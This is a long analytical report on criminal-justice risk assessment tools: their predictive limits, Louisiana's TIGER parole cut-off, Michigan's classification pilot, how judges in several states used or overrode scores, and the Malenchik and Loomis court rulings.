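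The rule is a theorem of probability and applies equally to a judge's hunch. The numbers used in the argument are less secure. The range of 2 to 6 is based on one public dataset and on what published AUCs imply. A tool can also raise its ratio by flagging only the most extreme scores, but it then misses more of the people who would be violent. If the scores of violent and non-violent people form bell curves of equal spread, a tool with an AUC of 0.70 could reach a ratio of 32 only with a cut-off so high that it caught fewer than one in 40,000 of those people. A tool with PATTERN's AUC of about 0.77 would catch fewer than one in 150 at that ratio.

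The base rates come from defendants whom judges released. If judges detain the most dangerous people, the rate among all defendants is higher. This makes the analysis less conservative, contrary to Pollanen's claim, because flags are right more often when the base rate is higher. The correction is probably too small to justify the tools. Doubling the base rate from 3% to 6% would raise the PPV of a flag like COMPAS's from 12% to 22%. A similar doubling would roughly account for violent crimes that never lead to an arrest.

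The limit is also less severe over longer periods. PATTERN's violence scale covers three years, and about a third of the men it rated medium or high risk had a new arrest for violence, well above 12% but still below half.

The 50% benchmark is itself a choice, borrowed from the "more likely than not" standard in civil cases. A 12% chance of violence might justify a weekly call from a pretrial officer, but jail is much harder to justify. Pollanen recommends that courts not rely on a "high risk for violence" label for confident detention decisions when its positive predictive value is below 20%, and that reports to judges state how often the label is right.

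Pollanen also argues that if two groups are equally violent but police record more arrests and missed court dates among the non-violent members of one, a tool that counts such records will wrongly flag more of that group. This lowers the tool's likelihood ratio and PPV for that group. In the worked example, ten risk factors are each present in 15% of non-violent people in one group and 35% in the other. The false positive rates are 1.1% and 14.8%, and at a base rate of 3% the PPVs are 64% and 11%.

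The direction of this effect is convincing, but its size is not. The example gives the less-policed group a ratio of 57, about ten times the best ratio the paper gives for any real tool. The paper also finds that COMPAS's false positive rate for violence was 2.9 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants, although Black defendants had only 1.8 times as many risk factors on average. That fits the model, but the gap could also come from differences in base rates, which the model assumes are equal.

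### Louisiana's TIGER

Louisiana attaches one of the heaviest consequences in the country to a cut-off. Its tool, TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry), came out of a 2014 federal initiative to help states reduce their prison populations. Louisiana State University researchers and the state corrections department developed it with a $1.75 million federal grant. Keith Nordyke, a lawyer who helped create it, told ProPublica that prisons were supposed to give the people at highest risk extensive addiction counselling, therapy and job training. According to the Bureau of Justice Assistance, a 2017 award of $999,986 was to pay for services to 1,000 people at moderate to high risk, 100 in each of ten parishes (Louisiana's counties).

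The state began using the scores in parole decisions in 2018. LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021) presents TIGER as a way to get people out of prison. An older 13-question tool had rated most prisoners medium risk. TIGER, which was built from the records of more than 100,000 people released over 15 years, rated most of them low risk. One man left Angola prison after 44 years partly because of his low score.

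LSU reports that TIGER is at least 80% accurate, compared with 62% for the older tool, but does not say what cut-off or test produced the figure. About 42% of people released in Louisiana were returning to prison within five years, so rating everyone low risk would have been right about 58% of the time. An accuracy of 80% would be far better than the 65% COMPAS achieved in Florida, so the claim needs more evidence than a university news article provides.

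Before 2024, a low-risk rating made parole easier to get but was not essential. A prisoner who had one, and who met several other conditions, needed two votes from a three-member panel. Other eligible prisoners needed all three. Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 5* (2024), which became Act 11, made the conditions compulsory for everyone and required a unanimous vote as well. A prisoner must now:

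- have no major disciplinary offence in the 36 months before becoming eligible, up from 12
- complete 100 hours of pre-release courses, where the prison offers them
- complete drug treatment, if it applies
- complete a literacy, adult education or job skills course, or earn a high-school equivalency certificate
- have a low-risk rating from a validated tool that the corrections secretary approves.

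Prisoners must meet the first four conditions as well as the TIGER requirement, although ProPublica calls TIGER the sole measure of eligibility. They can meet those four by behaving well and taking courses, but nothing they do towards rehabilitation lowers their TIGER score. According to ProPublica, TIGER mostly uses facts from before the current sentence, including the crimes committed, work history, age at first arrest, marijuana convictions and past parole revocations. The Act also does not define "low", so the corrections secretary could open or close parole to thousands of people by approving a different tool.

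The Act took effect on 1 August 2024. The Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest* (2024) describes a companion law that ended parole, with some exceptions, for crimes committed on or after that date. TIGER therefore mainly controls parole for people who were already serving sentences. In *Our Perspective on Louisiana’s 2024 Crime Special Session* (2024), Parole Project, a group that helps released prisoners, expected people who were then eligible to remain so. But the state cancelled at least 70 hearings between August and mid-December because of prisoners' scores. About 13,000 people, nearly half the prison population, had moderate or high ratings, though some of them could not have sought parole anyway.

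One of the cancelled hearings was Calvin Alexander's. He was 70 and nearly blind, used a wheelchair, and had served more than half of a 20-year sentence for drug offences. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade, enrolled in drug treatment and kept a clean disciplinary record. Two months before his September hearing, officials wrote that his moderate rating made him ineligible. Past parole revocations weigh heavily in the score, and the state had revoked his parole from a 1994 drug conviction because he drank and stayed out after curfew. The TIGER inputs that ProPublica lists include age at first arrest but not current age, whereas PATTERN gives older men fewer points.

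Alonzo Allen had the same score and a similar record, but his hearing was in 2021. His warden praised his work on his addictions, a board member asked whether the score might be wrong, and the board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later he was working as a truck driver and had not violated his parole. His case shows that the old rule let a board consider evidence the formula left out. It does not prove that the score was wrong, since many people rated moderate risk never return to prison.

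The cut-off also fits poorly with fear of violent crime. Nordyke told LSU that in 15 years of releases, nobody convicted of second-degree murder had returned to prison, and that he would rather live next to a murderer than a drug user or drunk driver. A score that forecasts any return to prison will therefore tend to exclude people like Alexander before people convicted of murder.

The bill's author, Senator Patrick McMath, defended it as a way to clear unrealistic applications so that the board could concentrate on the most deserving prisoners. But the board's reports show that the number of cases it heard fell by 40% between 2016 and 2023. The board's chair, Sheryl Ranatza, said that Governor Jeff Landry's changes would improve public safety. The corrections department did not answer ProPublica's questions about the tool.

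Verite News' *Louisiana paroles its lowest number of prisoners in 20 years* (2026) counts 185 people paroled under Landry, against 858 in the two years before he took office in January 2024. Hearings cancelled because of scores cannot account for the whole drop. Monthly paroles fell by 26, from 32 in 2023 to six after the Act took effect, while the state was cancelling about 16 hearings a month because of scores. Even if all of those hearings would have ended in release, other changes must have mattered, such as the unanimous vote requirement and Landry's five appointments to the seven-member board. But the count of cancelled hearings leaves out people who never got a date, so it may understate the score's effect.

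Several legal scholars think the Act may break the constitutional ban on increasing a punishment after the crime. Sonja Starr of the University of Chicago told ProPublica that it appears to, because the chance of parole has traditionally been part of a sentence and a prisoner cannot lower the score. The legislature has not made broad changes to the law. Parole Project's *Advancing Reentry* (2026) describes a new re-entry programme for women as the main gain of the 2026 session, and the Louisiana Legislature's *HB280* (2026) only consolidated repetitive wording on parole eligibility. ProPublica has also reported that Landry set aside the parole limits for undocumented immigrants so they could be deported.

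The cost will grow as people serve longer terms. *Louisiana's Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More* (Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara, 2026) cites a forecast by the Crime and Justice Institute, a research organisation, that the rollback of parole will double the prison population by 2034 and require about $2 billion in new prisons. The governor's office has dismissed such concerns.

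### Michigan's security levels

Michigan is testing a score whose consequence is easier to reverse. On 1 December 2026 the state's corrections department began piloting a new classification tool at selected men's prisons. It developed the tool with Recidiviz, a nonprofit that supplies software to criminal justice agencies in 19 states. The tool helps to place people in one of four security levels (I, II, IV and V). According to the department's announcement, reprinted in WHMI's *New Prisoner Classification System Announced By MDOC*, reviews will use continuously updated data instead of information collected on a schedule. A prisoner's recent behaviour should therefore be able to change the level, which Louisiana's rule prevents.

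The department expects the tool to predict violence about 30% more accurately. Daily Press' *State launches new prisoner classification system, goal to reduce inmate violence* (2026) instead gives the goal as a 30% reduction in the risk of violence. More accurate predictions reduce assaults only if staff place people differently because of them and the new placements are safer.

The practical effect of a 30% improvement is also unclear. CBS News reports 355 assaults on Michigan prison staff and 527 on prisoners in 2025. Among about 32,000 prisoners, that is 28 assaults per 1,000, or a base rate of about 2.8% if a different person committed each one. A flag with COMPAS's likelihood ratio of 4.3 would be right 11% of the time. If "30% more accurate" meant a 30% higher ratio, it would be right 14% of the time. The department may be forecasting a longer period or a wider range of violence, which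 would raise both the 11% and 14% figures.

In *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*, Cartwright (2026) notes that the announcement does not explain how the department calculated the 30%, what information the tool uses, whether staff can override it, or how the state will check for bias. Recidiviz says its wider platform uses AI, but the department does not describe this tool that way.

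Prisoners at lower security levels may have access to vocational training and higher education that others do not, so a wrong flag can keep someone out of courses that would help at a parole hearing. Hakim Crampton of Citizens for Prison Reform, an advocacy group, told Daily Press about a man who was denied parole because officials had classified him as a gang member. A review later found that he had left the gang years earlier, and he then joined a programme and went home.

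The number of high-security beds will limit where Michigan can set its cut-offs. The Michigan Department of Corrections' *MDOC Adding Hundreds of New High-Security Beds to Increase Prison Safety* (2026) announces 870 more of these beds, enough for nearly 3% of the state's prisoners. If the tool rates fewer people as dangerous than there are high-security beds, officials will have a reason to lower the cut-off.

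The pilot will also be hard to evaluate from assaults alone. If the tool sends a man to Level V and he assaults nobody, the forecast may have been wrong, or the tighter security may have worked. The department could better distinguish these explanations by also scoring men at prisons outside the pilot, without changing their security levels, and counting how many of those with high scores later assault someone.

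## What judges and officials do with the scores

An accurate tool can have little effect on officials' decisions. Suppose it correctly rates 600 of 1,000 defendants as low risk, and judges were already releasing 580 of them. Even if every judge follows the tool, only 20 more people go home. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* (2025) therefore argues that researchers should measure how predictions affect decisions, as well as how often the predictions come true.

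The New York bail simulation left overrides out, but researchers in several states have studied how judges use them.

### Gains that faded in Kentucky

In June 2011 Kentucky's legislature required judges to consider each defendant's risk score and recommended that they set no money bail for anyone rated low or moderate risk, though judges could still set it. The law could change many decisions, because in the months before it 90% of cases had a low or moderate score, but judges allowed release without money bail in only 32% of those, according to *Who decides?* (McKay 2025), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis.

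In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the law professor Megan Stevenson compared trends in more than a million Kentucky cases before and after the law. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months. By the start of 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said.

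The number of people who left jail changed even less. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), a legal advocacy group, full compliance would have raised the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants by 37 percentage points, but it rose by only four. Some people who no longer had to post bail would probably have paid it and been released anyway. Stevenson also found that missed court dates and new offences rose along with releases.

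The 2011 law changed several things at once, so a comparison over time cannot show which change affected judges' decisions. The economist Alex Albright separated the effect of the recommendation from that of the score. Before and after the law, staff gave each defendant up to 24 points, and the high-risk category began at 14. A hypothetical defendant with a pending case (seven points), a past misdemeanour conviction (two), a history of drug abuse (two) and no verified local address (two) would have 13 points. That made him moderate risk, so after June 2011 the state recommended no money bail. A past felony conviction would have added one point and put him in the high-risk group, for which the law made no recommendation.

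*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) compared the gap in bail decisions between people just below and just above 14 points before and after the law took effect. Decisions to set no money bail rose by about half for people just below the line, and by 10 to 15 percentage points across all low- and moderate-risk cases. Part of the increase may have come from judges who looked at the scores only once the law required it. A revised version (Albright, 2025) estimated that judges were already using the risk levels in about 80% of cases, and that the effect of the recommendation alone was 30% to 40% for defendants near the line. The increase was also about 15 percentage points for people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Even without a score, judges could easily see that these people were low risk, so the recommendation must have mattered for some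 other reason.

### Young defendants in Virginia

Virginia's sentencing tool, which recommended alternatives to prison or jail for low-risk nonviolent offenders, put much less pressure on judges. A prosecutor or probation officer filled in the form and ticked a box marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" if the person scored below the cut-off. Judges could ignore the recommendation without giving a reason, because an alternative punishment and an ordinary guideline sentence both counted as following the guidelines.

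*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared people who scored just above and just below the cut-off for a recommendation of diversion from prison or jail. The two groups were otherwise similar. Those who just qualified were six percentage points less likely to be sent to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The score therefore influenced judges, but they diverted fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion.

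Stevenson and Doleac compared nonviolent defendants who were eligible for the tool with felony defendants who were not, before and after its statewide launch in July 2002. They used felony sentences from fiscal years 2000 to 2004 and excluded courts that had piloted an earlier version. Overall incarceration of the eligible group did not change, but judges shifted it from people with low scores to people with high ones. This should have reduced crime if the scores had improved judges' forecasts. However, the researchers found no robust fall in new felony convictions within three years of sentencing, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

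Age explained much of this. Young defendants scored high, but judges continued to treat youth as a reason for leniency. The table shows how the tool changed outcomes for defendants under 23 relative to older ones, and how it would have changed them in a simulation where judges always followed the recommendation.

| Change for young defendants, relative to older ones | Actual | With full compliance |
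|---|---|---|
| Chance of prison or jail | +4 points | +15 points |
| Sentence length | +12% | +53% |

A judge who is lenient with a 19-year-old with a high score may understand the risk but consider the teenager less to blame. Stevenson and Doleac conclude that earlier studies, including the New York simulation, probably mistook some of these choices for errors of prediction. In the published version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) report that strict compliance would have reduced incarceration overall but led to longer sentences for young people. Whether the judges' overrides did harm depends on how much weight a sentence should give to youth, which validation studies cannot settle.

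Stevenson and Doleac also tested two other explanations. One was that prison made high-risk people more likely to reoffend, but they found that incarceration reduced recidivism for up to seven years after sentencing. The other was that the forecasts were too weak to help. Even a formula the researchers built themselves explained less than 3% of the variation in recidivism, although it could still sort many people by risk. They could not tell how much of this risk information judges already had.

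### Mistakes that the public can see

A judge who releases someone learns of the mistake if that person misses court or commits a crime, and the local newspaper may learn of it too. If a judge detains someone who would have come to court and committed no crime, nobody can detect the mistake. McKay describes a man arrested in Fayette County, Kentucky, in 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges, whose judge set bail at $7,500. He could not pay and spent 83 days in jail before trial, so nobody can know whether he would have come to court if released.

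Albright thinks that Kentucky's recommendations worked by changing this imbalance. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the advice can share the blame with the legislature that gave it. This would explain why judges released more people whom they already knew to be low risk. Albright could not observe judges' motives, but cites supporting evidence from Hausman (2024), who found that Immigration and Customs Enforcement's release rate fell by half after the agency removed release recommendations from its risk tool. That evidence is weaker because the tool's predictions changed at the same time.

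A high score on Virginia's tool for sex offenders raised the top of the recommended sentencing range by 50%, 100% or 300%, and no score lowered it. People just above a cut-off received sentences 34% longer than people just below. Yet average sentences for people convicted of rape fell after the state introduced the tool, although the state had wanted to lengthen them. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover for leniency. They call this the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after the offender whose case featured in political attack advertisements in the 1980s. This is speculative, but judges told them in interviews that releasing someone who reoffends is worse for a judge than holding someone who would not have reoffended.

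*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before a vote, judges facing competitive partisan elections were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Rates of pretrial misconduct barely changed, so the extra detentions did little to improve safety.

### The same score, treated differently

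When judges choose whether to follow a recommendation, people with the same score can receive different treatment. The 2024 version of Albright's paper found that Kentucky's lenient recommendations helped Black defendants less than White defendants with the same risk score. Most of the difference arose because judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendations.

This kind of gap can arise even if no judge treats the two groups differently. In a hypothetical state, two judges each hear 1,000 cases with the same moderate score. Judge A sets no money bail in 60% of cases and Judge B in 30%, regardless of the defendant's race.

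| No money bail | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 480 of 800 | 120 of 200 |
| Judge B | 60 of 200 | 240 of 800 |
| Both | 540 of 1,000 (54%) | 360 of 1,000 (36%) |

To close this gap, the state would have to persuade Judge B to follow the recommendations more often. Training individual judges to avoid bias would not close it.

Some judges may also interpret the same risk label differently depending on the defendant's race. Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices* describes a 2019 study that found judges rejected release recommendations more often for Black defendants rated moderate risk than for White defendants with the same rating. Stevenson told the outlet that "moderate" seemed to mean low risk for a White defendant and "a signal of higher risk" for a Black one.

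Stevenson and Doleac found no effect of Virginia's risk scores on racial disparities statewide, though their estimates could not rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' relative sentence lengths. Disparities grew in the courts where the scores influenced judges most, even though the same formula applied to every defendant. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were also more lenient to White defendants with high scores than to Black defendants with the same scores.

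### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

The Kentucky and Virginia studies depend on assumptions about what would have happened without the tool, and a randomised trial needs fewer of them. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers calculated the Public Safety Assessment for each defendant and used the last digit of the case number to randomise whether the judge saw it. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) analysed about 1,900 first arrests from the trial's first year. Showing the score to the judge had little overall effect on bail decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. The researchers found suggestive evidence that it led to more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones for men rated risky.

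The trial shows that the score did not greatly change decisions in one county, but the trial was too small to rule out a modest effect. If judges set cash bail in 30% of cases, chance could easily produce a difference of up to about four percentage points between two groups of 950, which is as large as the entire rise in releases in Kentucky.

### New Jersey's fall in jail numbers

Supporters of bail tools cite New Jersey's reform most often. From 1 January 2017 the state almost abolished money bail and gave judges Public Safety Assessment scores. Judges can reject the tool's recommendations, although Liu and colleagues describe the reform as replacing judges' discretion with an algorithm. The same law allowed judges to detain dangerous defendants after a hearing, set deadlines for indictment and trial, and created a statewide service to supervise people on release.

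The state judiciary counted 8,899 people in jail awaiting trial at the end of 2015 and 4,995 at the end of 2018, a fall of 44%. The number had already dropped to 7,173 by the end of 2016, before the law took effect and when only a few pilot counties were using the score. That early drop was about 44% of the total decline and may have happened partly because courts and police were preparing for the law.

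An evaluation by the research organisation MDRC (2019) found that police also made fewer arrests for the least serious charges after the reform, and in more cases issued a summons instead of seeking a warrant. People released with a summons avoid jail before any judge sees a score. MDRC also found that defendants spent less time in jail in the month after arrest, but it evaluated the reforms as a package. Liu and colleagues themselves warn that the effect of risk tools is hard to separate from that of the wider reforms introduced with them.

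The same caution applies to two more favourable results that Brookings cites. Release rates rose in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, after it adopted the Public Safety Assessment in 2014, with no change in pretrial misconduct. A study of Virginia's pretrial tool from 2012 to 2014 suggested detention and misconduct could both fall. Counties that adopt a tool have usually already decided to hold fewer people, so some of the change might have happened without it. Still, the results suggest that a county that wants to release more people can do so without more missed court dates or crime.

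### Scores that nobody uses

Pennsylvania's legislature wanted its Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument to help judges find candidates for alternatives to prison, while critics feared that it would worsen racial bias. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), based on interviews with 23 judges and other officials, found that judges overwhelmingly ignored it and called it "useless", "boring" and "a non-thing". Interviews cannot measure the tool's effect on sentences, but a score that judges do not read cannot divert people from prison or add to bias. In Virginia, by contrast, *Judging Risk*, by Brandon Garrett and John Monahan, found that judges' use of the state's tool varied widely.

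Lawyers have resisted predictions meant to help their own side. In *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026) gave public defenders software that predicted a client's likely sentence. The defenders had expressed strong interest beforehand, and in tests the software predicted sentences more accurately than they did, but they used it so little that the researchers could not measure any effect on sentencing.

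In interviews, some defenders doubted that the benefit was worth changing their routine for. Some distrusted a formula that lacked facts they knew about the case, even though its predictions were better than their own. Ethical questions about its design also reduced trust. Because the software predicted court decisions rather than defendants' behavior, the experiment provides little evidence about risk scores. But it weakens the idea that officials ignore tools only because they disagree with the policy behind them, since these lawyers had good reason to want the information.

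### Whether overrides improve on the tool

Brookings argues that judges must be able to overrule a tool because unusual facts can always affect a person's risk, but concedes that this may reduce accuracy and consistency. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang tested how often judges' overrides improve decisions, using bail data from one US city from October 2016.

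A judge may override a tool simply because she prefers to release more people, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants, and 120 of those released miss court or are arrested again. If releasing the 800 people with the lowest scores would have led to only 104 such cases, her choices about whom to release made the result worse. If she had merely moved the cut-off, she would have released the same 800 people as the algorithm, and the totals would be equal.

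By this test, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. The researchers found suggestive evidence that these judges made more use of relevant facts the algorithm lacked and were less likely to overreact to striking events. Human judgment can therefore improve on a score, as Meehl's example of the professor with a broken leg implied.

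The comparison counts only misconduct, so a judge who knowingly released a 19-year-old instead of a safer 45-year-old would appear to have made a mistake, although Virginia's judges might have defended the choice. Some of the 90% may be competently pursuing a different aim.

The results of the Dane County trial were more favorable to judges. In a later analysis of its data, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues found that the recommendations did not significantly improve the accuracy of decisions to impose cash bail, and that following the tool alone would generally have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge. This is compatible with the findings of Angelova and colleagues, who matched release rates and so tested only the choice of whom to release. The Dane County analysis used the recommendations as they stood, so a badly placed cut-off would count against the tool even if it ranked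 people well. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, concludes that comparisons between human and algorithmic prediction are difficult and give mixed results.

Human discretion is an unreliable safeguard against a tool's errors. It worked for Alonzo Allen, whom Louisiana's parole board released in 2021 despite his moderate score, but it also let Kentucky judges gradually return to money bail for people the state had recommended they release. A rule that removes discretion, like Louisiana's present one, applies the formula's mistakes to everyone.

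Brookings proposes that judges explain in detail each time they depart from a recommendation. Virginia offers some indirect support. Judges there had to justify in writing any sentence outside the guidelines, and about 80% of sentences complied. They did not have to justify refusing to divert a low-risk offender, and they refused more than half the time. But the guidelines may have been closer to what judges already wanted to do, so the contrast does not prove that written reasons change decisions. Stevenson and Doleac doubt that a tool can bring about reform unless judges face a meaningful penalty for departing from its recommendations.

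## How courts have ruled on scores in sentencing, bail and parole

Appeals courts have seldom had to decide whether a risk score was accurate, because a judge can usually set the score aside. Defendants have argued that scores are unreliable or secret, that they punish people for what others like them have done, and that some take a person's sex into account. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin heard these arguments and upheld the sentences, mainly because each sentencing judge had given other reasons.

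### Indiana lets judges use scores as a supplement

The main early ruling is the Indiana Supreme Court's *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010). Malenchik, who was 20, had pleaded guilty to receiving stolen property and admitted being a habitual offender. Probation staff scored him 41 out of 54 on the LSI-R, which is high risk, and a separate questionnaire, the SASSI, indicated that he was probably dependent on alcohol or drugs. The judge mentioned both results twice during the hearing and sentenced him to six years, with two suspended.

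The court upheld the sentence unanimously. It held that a score is neither an aggravating nor a mitigating circumstance and must not determine the total length of a sentence. One reason was that the LSI-R depends partly on the interviewer's opinions, which may differ from what the judge concludes from the evidence. Judges could still use scores, and "if possible should", when deciding whether to suspend all or part of a sentence and how to design probation. Defendants also cannot claim a low score as a mitigating circumstance, as a man convicted of child molesting had tried to do with his relatively low LSI-R score in the companion case, *J.S. v. State* (2010).

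Malenchik also argued that the tools had not been shown to be reliable enough for expert evidence. In Indiana, as in many states, the ordinary rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing, but due process still forbids a sentence based on unreliable information. The court decided from published research that the LSI-R met this looser standard. It cited a validation from Iowa and a Pennsylvania study with contrary findings, but no test of the LSI-R on people sentenced in Indiana. Malenchik objected that the tool counts family trouble and poverty, and the court replied that state law already requires presentence reports to describe a defendant's family and finances.

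The distinction between the length of a sentence and how a person serves it is hard to maintain. Suppose a judge gives two men six-year sentences but suspends four years for the one with a low score. The other man will spend up to four more years in prison because of his score.

### Eric Loomis's sentence

Six years later, in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered a tool whose formula was secret. Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He said he had driven it only afterwards, and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other three charges but had them "read in", a Wisconsin practice that lets a judge consider dismissed charges.

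Loomis's presentence report included a COMPAS assessment that rated him high risk on all three scales: pretrial, general and violent recidivism. The report warned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether to imprison someone. The prosecutor cited them anyway as factors in choosing the sentence. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized". Loomis received 11 of a possible 17 and a half years, with six in prison and five under supervision.

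Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. David Thompson, a forensic psychologist, testified for him that the court did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The judge replied that he had used COMPAS only to corroborate his conclusions and would have imposed the same sentence without it. Loomis then argued on appeal that the court's use of COMPAS violated his right to due process in three ways.

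### Accurate information and a secret formula

Defendants have a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and Loomis argued that he could not check his score's accuracy because Northpointe kept the weights a trade secret. He relied on *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which the US Supreme Court overturned a death sentence because the judge had used a report that the defence had not seen in full. Wisconsin's courts had extended the principle to ordinary presentence reports.

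The Wisconsin court considered the comparison imperfect. Loomis and the judge had the same COMPAS report, which listed 21 questions and answers about his record. The answers showed 12 past arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. Loomis could correct any wrong answer and argue that other facts made the score misleading.

This protects a defendant against a clerk's mistake, but neither he nor the judge could find a mistake in the formula without knowing its weights.

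The court reviewed the evidence on accuracy. A New York study had found COMPAS satisfactory. A 2007 review for California's prison system had found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted recidivism there, but a 2010 study for the same agency found that its general recidivism scale, though not its violent recidivism scale, met the conventional AUC standard of 0.70. ProPublica's analysis had come out seven weeks before the ruling. Wisconsin had chosen COMPAS as its statewide tool in 2012 but had not yet completed its own validation study. The court said that it was in no position to judge the research, and it did not require judges to wait for a Wisconsin study before using the scores.

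### A sentence for the individual

Wisconsin law requires a sentence to fit the individual defendant. Loomis argued that COMPAS led the court to treat him as a member of a statistical group instead, and according to the developer's guide, the tool does predict how groups behave. The state corrections department gave the example of a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failure under supervision, who will score medium or high for violence even without ever having committed a violent offence.

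The court accepted that a sentence determined by a score might violate due process. But it held that considering a score along with other facts gives the judge more complete information and so helps the judge fit the sentence to the individual. Indiana's court had reasoned similarly when it rejected a lower court's view that scoring interferes with the judge's duty to consider each person.

Loomis's objection has a weakness, because a judge who imprisons someone for a long record is also reasoning from what other people with long records have done, as any forecast must. A sentence is individual in a more useful sense if the judge can notice facts that the general pattern leaves out, such as the broken leg of Meehl's professor. The department expected its own staff to disagree with COMPAS in about 10% of cases, and the court expected judges to use similar discretion. But a judge can't tell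 whether the score leaves out a fact without knowing what it already includes.

### Gender as an input

Loomis also argued that COMPAS took his sex into account, but he and the state disagreed about how. He believed that being male counted as a risk factor. The state said that men and women answer the same questions and that the tool then compares each person with a reference group of their own sex.

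Separate reference groups for men and women can lower a man's score, while points for being male raise it. Suppose a man's answers give him a higher total than 60% of men and 90% of women. On COMPAS's ten-point scale, he gets a 7 when compared with men only. He gets an 8 when compared with a group that is half men and half women, because he is above 75% of that group. A woman with the same answers gets a 10 when compared with women only. If women reoffend less often than men who give the same answers, her 10 would greatly overstate her risk compared with his 7.

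The court did not settle how COMPAS accounted for gender. It held that including gender makes the scores more accurate, because men on average reoffend more often than women, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on gender. The conclusion about accuracy is doubtful, since comparing people only with others of their own sex can hide this difference in risk.

Loomis had also cited *Craig v. Boren* (1976), in which the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 and men only at 21. The Court held that Oklahoma's statistics did not justify the difference. But that case was about equal protection, and Loomis had made only a due process claim, so whether a sentencing tool may count a person's sex remains an open constitutional question.

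### What judges may do with COMPAS

All seven justices upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use the scores in later cases. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and a score may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can safely be supervised in the community. Judges must name other factors that independently support the sentence.

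Yet the court also allowed judges to use COMPAS to divert low-risk offenders from prison. A judge who sends a person with a low score to a treatment programme and a person with the same record but a high score to prison has used the scores to decide who is imprisoned. The two rules are compatible only if the score is one consideration among several, and an appeals court cannot easily tell from a transcript how much it counted.

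Every presentence report with a COMPAS score must now carry five warnings. The table lists them alongside the information a judge would need to adjust the score.

| Required warning | What the judge would need to know |
|---|---|
| The developer has kept the weights secret | Which facts raised this person's score, and by how much |
| Scores identify high-risk groups, not a particular high-risk individual | How many people with this score reoffend |
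| Some studies question whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk | Whether it overstated this person's risk |
| The comparison is with a national sample, and Wisconsin has not validated the tool | Whether people with this score reoffend more or less often in Wisconsin |
| The tool was built for the corrections department, not for sentencing | Whether it is accurate for the people and decisions in a sentencing court |

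The court intended the warnings to change as research appeared, so a completed Wisconsin study would replace the statement that none existed.

Two justices wrote separate opinions. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack stressed that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it, because the main opinion sometimes used "consider" and "rely on" interchangeably. Justice Shirley Abrahamson would have required judges to explain on the record the strengths, weaknesses and relevance of any tool they consider. She also disclosed that the court had understood little about COMPAS. The justices repeatedly asked both sides at oral argument how it worked and got few answers, and the court had refused a brief from Northpointe on the tool's history and accuracy. Abrahamson cited a study in which four facts (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of past arrests) predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did.

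### Discounting a score that nobody can examine

The ruling relies on judges to give the score the right weight once they have been warned about it. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016), the tool's developer had said that he did not design it for sentencing and would not disclose the formula. In *Algorithmic Injustice*, a law journal article published in December 2016, Freeman argued that the court had failed to protect defendants' due process rights.

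A warning that nobody has validated a tool locally can reasonably lead a judge to treat its scores with more caution, but it doesn't show whether the scores are too high or too low. The judge should raise the forecast if Wisconsin's offenders reoffend more often than the national sample, and lower it if they reoffend less often. The warning about minority offenders is even harder to apply, because a judge who lowered a Black defendant's score for that reason would be taking race into account at sentencing, which the Constitution generally forbids.

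Secrecy also makes it easy to count the same fact twice. Suppose 40% of offenders in a state reoffend, and a record like the defendant's is three times as common among those who do. His odds of reoffending rise from 2:3 to 2:1, a 67% risk. If his score is high only because of that record, the risk is still 67%. A judge who treats the score as separate evidence of the same strength will triple the odds again and arrive at a risk of 86%. Loomis's judge listed his history, his record under supervision and the risk tools one after another, although the COMPAS scales rest largely on criminal history. Indiana's court had dismissed this worry, reasoning that sentencing evidence is often repetitive.

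A judge could avoid the error by using the score in place of an unaided estimate. Research comparing formulas with experts would often support doing so, but Roggensack's opinion forbids it as reliance on the score. Under the Wisconsin rule, a judge can most safely mention a score when it agrees with what the judge already thinks, which is when it is least useful.

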